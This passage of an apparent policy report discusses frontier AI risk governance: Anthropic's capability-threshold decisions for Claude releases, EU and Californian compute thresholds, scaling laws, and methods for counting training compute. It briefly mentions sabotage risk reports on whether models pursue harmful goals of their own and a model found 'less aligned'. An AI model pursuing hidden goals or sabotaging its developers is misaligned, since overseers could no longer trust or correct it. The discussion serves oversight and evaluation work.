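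The 2026 policy also compares Anthropic with its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk, and will delay development until it can. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

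The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) lists similar frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. A rival's model can thus lower the standard for OpenAI's model, even though OpenAI's model is no safer.

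### What Anthropic compared and decided

Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in October 2025 under ASL-2, which requires lighter safeguards than the ASL-3 standard applied to the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, it chose ASL-2 because tests showed only limited risks of the model helping anyone produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* adds that the model also compared well with both larger models on many measures of alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. But Anthropic based the level on the weapons tests, which it ran on Haiku itself.

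A month later, Anthropic used a reference model to add a duty. Once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic's policy required a written argument that the model would not pursue harmful goals of its own. Anthropic found it hard to tell whether Opus 4.5 had reached that point, but judged in the model's *System Card* (2025) that it had not. It also promised a "sabotage risk report" meeting the same standard for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. It is much easier to tell whether a model is better than Opus 4.5 than whether it can replace a researcher.

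The promise took effect with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and Anthropic published the report on 10 February. The same day, it corrected Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, changing "all future models" exceeding Opus 4.5 to "all future frontier models". This restored the word "frontier" from the original promise. Under the corrected wording, a later small model that beats Opus 4.5 doesn't need a report if it isn't a frontier model by then.

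Anthropic kept Opus 4.6 at ASL-3, although most of its automated tests could no longer rule out the next level. The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed in the end that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had at first given answers suggesting that it could. When Anthropic contacted them, all five either had a different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but thinks the process is breaking down. He objects that the survey asked whether replacement was more likely than not, because he thinks even a 10 percent chance is too high to rule it out.

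Anthropic compared Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, with two reference models. It judged the new model significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in its latest risk report, but weaker than Claude Mythos Preview. It concluded that the risks were broadly similar to those it had already described and that catastrophic risk remained low. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz accepts the inference that if Mythos did not trigger the policy's stricter requirements, a weaker model should not either. He also notes that the policy's list of risks still omitted cyberattacks, despite Mythos. In May, Anthropic reasoned in much the same way in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, a model it said did not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview. It also ran cybersecurity benchmarks on Opus 4.8, separately from the policy's evaluations.

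Anthropic could not make this argument for Mythos 5 in June. Its *System Card* for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes Mythos 5 as the most capable model the company had trained, so there was no stronger model to use as a reference.

### When a weaker model is not a safer one

A model can be weaker than another overall but stronger in one dangerous field. While testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that some snapshots from its training did better on weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomy, so it counted the highest score that any snapshot achieved. If versions of one model differ like this, two separate models may differ more. The EU handles this well by comparing models separately for each risk, which is better than relying on a general statement that a model does not advance the frontier.

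Quick benchmarks can also miss an important difference. On a set of biology tasks, Opus 4.5 matched or slightly outperformed Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic had people work on a harder biology problem with each model's help, those who used Opus 4.5 scored substantially higher and made fewer critical errors, though still enough to make their plans unworkable. A company that compared only the benchmark scores might have considered the gain minor and skipped the trial. The EU clause relies on such scores, and its bar on "known" differences doesn't help much if nobody runs the slower test.

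A less capable model can also behave worse than a more capable one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was less aligned than more capable Opus and Mythos models. If an assessment found a stronger model safe because it behaved well, that finding would not carry over to Sonnet 5. A finding that depended on restricted access would not carry over either. Mythos 5 went only to a few trusted partners, and a weaker model on sale to everyone might do more harm. As written, the EU clause covers both problems, because it includes tendencies and safeguards in the comparison.

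Small gains can add up without a new full assessment if each new model can become the reference for the next. If a company treats a 1-point gain as negligible, then after ten releases its latest model could be 10 points above the last one that had a full assessment. The EU Code appears to prevent this by requiring the reference model to have completed the full process, unless it predates the Code. But the Code does not specify whether a model that used the exemptions counts as having completed that process. The AI Office should clarify that such a model does not count.

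The developer's control over the comparison is harder to fix. The developer picks the reference from among its own models, decides which benchmarks are relevant and judges whether a gain is minor. The EU clause removes the outside evaluators, who would be most likely to notice a choice made in the developer's favor, so the AI Office has to detect it from the paperwork.

Still, fully assessing every release would take time that evaluators are already short of. In 2024, Anthropic dropped its requirement for comprehensive testing every three months because it forced teams to run frequent tests when they could have been developing better ones. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Anthropic released Opus 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 within about six months, or some 130 working days. A team that spent 20 working days on each model would have spent 80 of those days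 on one risk in one company's large models.

Testers actually had much less time. Mowshowitz reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version of Opus 4.6, and that the testing company Apollo Research didn't have enough time for a formal assessment. If skipping Haiku's assessment gave such teams a month with the next Opus, the exemption would probably make both models safer. But the Code doesn't require companies to use the time that way, and the case for exempting the next Opus itself is much weaker.

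## Why equal compute does not mean equal capability

Anthropic's old policy compared models by effective compute because the same number of operations produces a better model each year. The laws in California, New York and the EU set their thresholds in raw operations. Those thresholds have a sound scientific basis only as long as developers keep using the same methods.

### What scaling laws predict

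A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's pretraining loss from its size, its data or its compute. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2020 that loss falls along a smooth curve as any of the three grows, and that the curve holds across several orders of magnitude, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. For compute, the law has this form:

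L = E + k / C^a

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which more compute cannot remove because text is partly unpredictable. The constant k sets how high the curve starts, and the constant a sets how quickly it falls. Both constants come from the data.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) puts the irreducible loss E at 1.9 and the exponent a at 0.093 for a modern model design. With those values, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by 10^−0.093, or about 0.81, so a model with a loss of 2.9 would improve to about 2.7. A 2022 DeepMind study, using different data, found an exponent of 0.154, so the same increase in compute would cut the reducible part by 30 percent. With either exponent, a model slightly above a compute threshold would have almost the same loss as one slightly below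 it.

Pretraining compute, C, is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. A developer can reach the same C with a large model and little text or a small model and a lot of text. The OpenAI researchers advised using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. Two years later, DeepMind showed that model size and training data should grow at the same pace. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that by 2023, switching to DeepMind's advice was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute.

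The formula predicts loss rather than the skills regulators care about. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) measured how compute relates to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark of difficult exam questions, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimate that ten times the compute would take a model from 50 percent to about 69 percent. Particular skills can improve less regularly. Heim and Koessler note that a gradual fall in loss sometimes comes with a sudden jump in what a model can do, and that larger models have done worse on a few tasks.

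### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler favor compute because developers can measure it before training and can't easily cut it without getting a worse model. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies because large training runs are expensive. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated that a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million in rented computing, compared with $7 million for 10^25.

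Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute thresholds of this kind are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her most direct evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the average best score of models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. These comparisons exaggerate the difference in compute, because a small model may have trained on much more text. But Mertens and colleagues compared compute itself and found that, even after adjusting for developer and release date, models at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as models at the 10th.

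For frontier models, the same study supports Heim and Koessler. Compute accounted for 80 to 90 percent of the performance of the top-scoring models, whose training compute grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period. A compute threshold is therefore a fairly good way to find the next record-breaking model, though it is a poor way to rank two models well below the record.

Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Heim and Koessler accept that the right level is very uncertain, but reply that a first filter only decides which models get a closer look, so a mistake is easy to correct. That is true for a harmless model above the line, whose developer runs some unnecessary tests, but not for a dangerous model below the line, because nobody has to look at it. Hooker points out that a compute count is the same whether or not a model has had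 safety training, and they similarly reply that the later tests should reveal the difference.

Finally, she objects that developers can exploit the definitions. Under the Biden order, a developer could have avoided the lower threshold for biological models by keeping biological data below half of the training mix. This would not have required using less compute, which Heim and Koessler rightly say reduces capability.

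There is better evidence that compute sets an upper limit on capability. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the score that only 2 percent of models exceed at each level of pretraining compute. At 10^24 FLOP, that score was 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems. On four of six benchmarks, limits fitted to models from one period also held for models from the next, while in mathematics the limit kept rising. If the limits were stable for years, a regulator could safely ignore models trained with little compute. But most of these tests covered only about three months. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold a year, it falls by a factor of only 1.3 in three months, which such a test could easily miss.

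### Four things that break the link

Better algorithms and data make a newer model more capable than an older one trained with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the recipes and collections. At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as multiplying compute by 12, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as multiplying it by 3.7. The later collections were larger and much more carefully filtered. Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well.

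Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, can save most of the compute. DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's early language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with about 3 percent of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, though both models are tiny by current standards. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, which had to be trained first, so distillation helps developers who are catching up more than those in the lead.

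**Reinforcement learning.** Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, the model it probably grew out of. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to scores for the GPT series and used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on a set of doctoral-level science questions. For Anthropic's models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20 percent more training compute than the models they came from. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no gain.

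The older scaling laws don't predict these gains because they describe pretraining, and RL uses compute differently. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that, for the Chinese model MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating attempts at the tasks took 43.8 percent of the RL compute, updating the model took 43.5 percent, and grading the attempts took 12.7 percent. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining compute made sense in May 2024, when post-training was a tiny share of the total and OpenAI's release of o1 was four months away.

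Part of o1's advantage came from the extra time it spent computing an answer to each question. Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, to separate the effect of thinking time from that of training, and found that the two contributed about equally. If the whole gain is tenfold, each contributed a factor of about 3.2, since 3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text.

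Users can use much more computing than that. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart in which performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase in computing. It adds that gains usually level off without further research, so a model like GPT-4 probably couldn't make good use of 100,000 times its normal computing. A threshold that included this computing would depend on how each customer uses the model, which the developer can't know when training ends.

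### Effective compute and how fast it grows

Researchers account for these gains with effective compute, which is a model's training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods relative to a baseline. If 2026 methods need a ninth of the compute that 2024 methods needed for the same result, a model trained in 2026 with 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 9 × 10^25 FLOP relative to the 2024 baseline.

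If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in three years. A developer could therefore train a model above the American threshold and, three years later, train an equally capable one below the European threshold.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their estimate that the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, usually rounded to 3. Ho and colleagues assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI cites a critique that this assumption could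 have inflated the growth rate as much as ninefold, and Mertens and colleagues have since found large differences between developers.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce the gains in experiments that added or removed one improvement at a time. They could account for a gain of about 2.1 times a year over the same period. Most of that came from DeepMind's advice on model size and training data and from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Both changes help more at larger scale. For small models, the total gain over the period was less than a hundredfold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues.

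If efficiency gains mostly go to developers with large budgets, a compute threshold misses fewer small models than the threefold rate implies. However, the experiments used no more than about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to runs more than ten thousand times larger. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that researchers may have found improvements that favour large scale because they were scaling up. If so, a limit on compute could push them towards improvements that do not favour large scale.

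Later estimates of algorithmic progress are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks, gives about 6× a year in its main analysis. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, looks at the models that reached each capability level with less compute than any earlier model. The median rate across levels is 16× a year, and the author's weighted average is 60×. Epoch AI's guess, which includes post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×.

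| Estimate | Yearly fall in required compute | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small pretraining runs | 1.57 times | 2.6 × 10^25 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, experiments and extrapolation | 2.1 times | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024), statistics on 231 models | about 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, many benchmarks | 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 |
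| Epoch AI, best guess for all training | 10 times | 10^23 |
| MIRI, weighted average for cheapest models | 60 times | 4.6 × 10^20 |

These studies measure different things. Patel and Han left out RL and machine-written text, and worked at a scale where some improvements hardly show. The higher estimates use benchmark scores of finished models, so they include some gains from post-training, and they may be too high if developers train specifically for the benchmarks. Small samples also make estimates unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Extrapolating from those two models would give a fivefold gain every month, or a gain of 5^12 (about 240 million) in a year.

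The last row of the table can't be right as a forecast. It implies that 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single A100 processor could perform in two and a half weeks, would match a $70 million training run. A rate of severalfold per year is plausible, but it is too uncertain for a legislature to write an automatic yearly adjustment into a threshold.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, so a compute threshold set between the two amounts would have covered the older, weaker model but not its successor.

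Epoch AI illustrates the saving with round figures. A model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new RL methods, a developer could get the same overall performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and no more on post-training than before. OpenAI could presumably have built an even better model by applying the methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and experiments, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. An Epoch AI analyst told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

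These figures cover only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, so the smaller final run depended on heavy use of compute elsewhere. Epoch AI also expected the reversal to be temporary. RL used little compute in 2025 because it started from such a small share of the total. By one estimate, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, and at that pace it would soon use as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5.

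### What happens to a fixed threshold

Over time, a fixed threshold misses more of the models it was meant to catch. It also covers more models and more developers, because computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, the largest training run three years from now will use 125 times as much compute as today's largest. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26.

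Cheaper hardware and better methods also combine to lower the price of a given capability. Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP and $70 million to train. If methods become three times more efficient each year, after three years it needs 27 times less compute. If each unit of compute also costs about 2.7 times less by then, the price falls to about $1 million. Many more developers could then afford it, and their training compute would be well below the American threshold.

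Whether a regulator should raise or lower a compute threshold depends on its purpose. A threshold meant to catch every model that can, say, help someone build a biological weapon has to fall as methods improve, while one meant to pick out the few most advanced models has to rise with the size of the largest runs. Hooker proposes setting the second kind automatically, at a percentile of the models released each year, and combining it with an index of several risk measures. The percentile would keep the number of covered models manageable, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once enough larger ones came out.

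## Counting and estimating training compute

To compare a model with a compute threshold, someone first has to work out how many operations its training took. Developers calculate this either from the size of the model and the amount of training text, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. Outsiders use the same methods but have to guess any figures the developer has not published.

### Two formulas

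The first method uses the approximation for pretraining from the previous section:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations (a multiplication and an addition) when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the program calculates how to adjust the parameters.

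The second method starts from the hardware:

C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful calculations. It is well below 100 percent because chips wait for data and for earlier calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, puts the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 percent. An outsider who knows everything except the utilisation can therefore misestimate training compute by up to a factor of three.

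### DeepSeek-V3 by both methods

The Chinese company DeepSeek published most of the inputs for its open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The model has 671 billion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of them, 37 billion, for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters do any work, so the first formula gives:

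6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 and a thirtieth of the US threshold of 10^26. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, six times the EU threshold.

For the second formula, DeepSeek reports 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a worked example for the H100 with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 50 percent. With those values:

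2.788 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP

This is about 50 percent more than the first result, which is a normal difference. Erben and colleagues found that the two kinds of estimate differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 models.

The second method's estimate also depends on how many binary digits, or bits, the computer uses to store each number. An H800 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The figure of 989 trillion is for 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit ones.

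| Method | Assumptions | Result in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and data | 37 billion active parameters | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Chips and time | 16-bit peak speed, 50 percent utilisation | 5.0 × 10^24 |
| Chips and time | 8-bit peak speed, 50 percent utilisation | 9.9 × 10^24 |
| Chips and time | 8-bit peak speed, 60 percent utilisation | 1.2 × 10^25 |

The last row would put DeepSeek-V3 above the European threshold. The first row is much more believable because it doesn't require a guess about utilisation. If it is right, DeepSeek's chips ran at about 17 percent of their 8-bit peak during pretraining, or 35 percent of their 16-bit peak. The model's training compute is far below 10^26 under any plausible assumption.

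DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. It reports 180,000 processor hours per trillion tokens, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 2.664 million hours, which is exactly its figure for pretraining. Anyone can also download the model and confirm the number of parameters, but the number of tokens and the hours are known only from DeepSeek's own report. The total leaves out earlier research and experiments, and the table of costs has no separate entry for the training examples that DeepSeek produced with its reasoning model R1.

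### What the Commission counts

The Commission's guidelines explain in more detail than any other official text whether such examples belong in the total. Under these guidelines, a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and certainly any that directly changes its parameters, so RL counts as well as pretraining.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
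| Pretraining, fine-tuning and RL | Yes |
| Generating synthetic (machine-written) data that stays private, including samples the developer throws away | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that the public can access | No |
| Training older models whose weights go into the new one | Yes |
| Training the larger model from which the new one is distilled | No |
| Training a separate model that scores outputs during RL | No |
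| Evaluations and attempts to break the model's safeguards | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |

A developer must count the compute used to generate samples, even those it rejects. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues use AlphaGo Zero to show how much a narrower rule could miss. This DeepMind program, which taught itself Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would have left out more than 99 percent of the compute. Generation takes a smaller share for language models, but in the RL run for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, generating attempts still took about as much compute as updating the model.

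The exemption for public data is easier to exploit. The Commission exempts this data because nobody may be able to tell public synthetic data from other public text, which makes sense when a developer collects text that strangers have put online. But suppose Heron, the imaginary company, spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on training and another 4 × 10^24 on generating practice text. Its total is 1.2 × 10^25, so it has to notify the Commission. If it publishes the practice text, the total falls to 8 × 10^24 and it no longer has to, even though the model is the same. Having to give its data to competitors might deter Heron, though perhaps not much if it publishes its models anyway.

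Compute used in distillation is also only partly counted. If a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train generates private training text for a smaller one, the developer counts the compute used to generate the text but not the 10^26 FLOP. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, suggests that California may need to include the larger model's training compute, because a developer could otherwise train a large model, distil it and release only the small one. Including it would close that gap, but a small model with modest abilities would then count as a frontier model because of the compute used to train the larger one.

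### When to estimate, and how precisely

A provider should first estimate training compute before the main pretraining run starts, when it plans the run and sets aside the computing power. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring the total, even after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of pretraining as part of the same model, so a model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can cross the threshold a year later through further reinforcement learning.

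The provider may use either formula, or any other method, if in its best judgement the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 7.7 × 10^24 could therefore have used 10^25 without exceeding the permitted error (7.7 × 1.3 ≈ 10). The provider must document its assumptions, and it gives the figure to two significant digits in a notification.

Erben and colleagues had recommended a stricter rule, under which providers would report the results of both formulas and the regulator would use the geometric mean. For DeepSeek-V3, this would be √(3.3 × 5.0) × 10^24 ≈ 4.1 × 10^24. The regulator could then treat a large gap between the two results as a possible sign of a mistake or an undercount. The Commission's rule is less work for providers, but it lacks this cross-check. It also leaves a provider near the threshold some room to choose the method with the lower result, since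 the two typically differ by more than the permitted 30 percent. Erben and colleagues were more lenient than the Commission on smaller items, and would have let providers ignore techniques that together took less than 20 percent of the total, unless the regulator asked about them.

The count also matters when a provider argues that its model is above the threshold but not among the most advanced. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25, along with benchmark results. It will compare the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, not with a fixed standard. This largely settles the date of comparison, which the Act leaves open.

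These rules appear not to have changed in 2026, and the European Commission still offers the July 2025 text for download. The EU amended the AI Act itself that year, but the amendments dealt with problems such as missing technical standards and the setting up of national authorities, according to a timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. But they show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, which it has been able to do with fines since 2 August 2026.

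### Companies that modify someone else's model

Thousands of companies fine-tune models that others have trained. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the fine-tuning significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it asks whether the fine-tuning used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

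For DeepSeek-V3, a third of the training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, equivalent to further training on 4.9 trillion tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. DeepSeek's post-training took 5,000 of the model's 2.788 million processor hours, or 0.2 percent. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third threshold, but expects it to matter more later.

A company that can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead. That is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it is any other general-purpose model. Most original models took more compute than the threshold for their category, so this fallback is usually stricter than a limit based on actual compute, and customers benefit when a developer publishes its figure.

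If the original model has systemic risk, a company that passes the test takes on the full set of duties for such models. It has to notify the Commission and assess the risks of its own version.

The rule's weakness is that a modification far below its threshold can still change a model a great deal. Erben and colleagues put fine-tuning at about 20 percent of the compute for DeepSeek's R1 and pretraining at 80 percent, but the fine-tuning produced disproportionately large gains in reasoning. An outside company that did the same to a downloaded model would have used only a quarter of the original compute (20 / 80), so it would count only as a modifier. In another case they cite, researchers raised a small model's score on a mathematics benchmark from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. The Commission could still apply its basic test of whether a change is significant, but only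 if it knew about the change.

### Airbnb and Qwen

The threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explain. This is close to the European approach when a developer updates its own model, but it is not clear what happens when a different company does the fine-tuning.

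Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which has more than $500 million in revenue and makes heavy use of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a Qwen model had taken more than 10^26 operations to train and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, Airbnb might count as a large frontier developer and have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Curl thinks the wording of the law seems to support this reading. Airbnb might not know whether it qualifies, because Alibaba has not disclosed how much compute it used.

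Outsiders can still estimate the training compute of some Qwen models. Alibaba has published the number of active parameters (22 billion) and training tokens (36 trillion) for the largest Qwen3 model it released in April 2025. The first formula gives about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of California's threshold, so Airbnb could fine-tune that model without worrying about crossing it. The problem will become real when a company publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP but keeps the parameter and token counts secret.

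Curl points out that if each company counted only its own work, application developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build products at or near the frontier on open-weight models and stay outside the law. He proposes counting compute cumulatively but covering only companies with a substantial business in AI development, which would include Google and Microsoft and leave out Airbnb. This seems to fit California better than the one-third rule, which would also exempt a company that used a tenth of the original compute to make an open-weight model much better at hacking. But the legislature would probably have to define a "substantial" AI business, since the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions.

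### Number precision, merged models and discarded runs

The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Erben and colleagues report that, at the same number of operations, a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. Developers could object that an 8-bit operation is less work for a chip than a 16-bit one, but a threshold is concerned with how capable the model becomes.

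Training compute is hard to count when a design needs far fewer ordinary operations. BitNet, an experimental type of model, replaces most multiplications with simple additions on numbers of about one bit. Erben and colleagues estimate from its energy use that the 6 in the first formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for a large model, which would reduce a count of 10^26 operations to about 2.7 × 10^24. They would count the operations the chips actually perform. The legal wording could also matter. The AI Act refers to floating-point operations, whereas SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations", so a developer would be less able to lower its count under SB 53 by switching to whole numbers.

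**Merged and reused models.** Developers sometimes average the weights of several models or build a mixture of experts from existing ones. The Commission adds up the training compute of all the models used. If Heron combines ten models that took 2 × 10^24 FLOP each, the total is 2 × 10^25, twice the European threshold, although each model was far below it. Erben and colleagues think this overstates the gain in capability and would count only the largest model, so Heron's total would start at 2 × 10^24. They concede that a developer could use this method to hide compute, but have seen no evidence that anyone does. Erben and colleagues would count the shared compute once and add the rest if the models have the same starting point. They would not add up compute for a system that only sends each question to one of several separate models, as GPT-5 did when it came out.

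Discarded runs are less controversial. The Commission leaves out compute spent on research that helps only because people learn from it, and Erben and colleagues would count only the final run. Neither position fully settles how to count a run that fails and restarts from an earlier point, a problem Ball and Ramakrishnan raised. The abandoned stretch did not shape the final weights, so the reasoning in both texts suggests leaving it out. Developers using the first formula can do this by entering only the tokens that the surviving run used, while those using the second must subtract the hours spent on the abandoned stretch. The problem did not arise for DeepSeek, which reports that it never had to go back to an earlier point.

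### Estimating the compute of closed models

For closed models, outsiders often lack the inputs to both formulas. Epoch AI, which keeps the best-known public database of training compute, estimates their compute from whatever it can find: statements by the developer, reports about the size and cost of the computing cluster, and comparisons, including of benchmark scores, with models whose compute is public.

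Leaked details can support an estimate of training compute, such as the figure of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100s. Each can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed, so the cluster could perform about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP a week. At a third of full speed, it would have needed about 13 weeks to reach 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is plausible because most training runs take two to four months.

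Epoch AI gives a 90 percent probability that the true value is within a factor of 3 of an estimate it labels "confident", a factor of 10 of one it labels "likely" and a factor of 30 of one it labels "speculative". These ranges are wide compared with the gap between the legal thresholds. A "likely" estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP has a range of 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26, so the model could be below the European threshold or well above the American one. A model with a "confident" estimate of 2 × 10^25 could also be below the European threshold, because the range extends down to about 7 × 10^24.

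Researchers who estimate training compute from benchmark scores assume that the developer was about as efficient as others, so they overstate the compute used by an unusually efficient developer. These estimates also can't be used to check whether compute predicts capability, because the researchers have already assumed that it does.

### How one estimate changed in December 2026

Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP to pretrain each of the Claude Opus 4 models. He based this partly on the hardware he thought Anthropic had and the profit margin it would make on the model at a given size. In early December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 had taken no more than 10^26 FLOP. Nesov revised his guess in a comment on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

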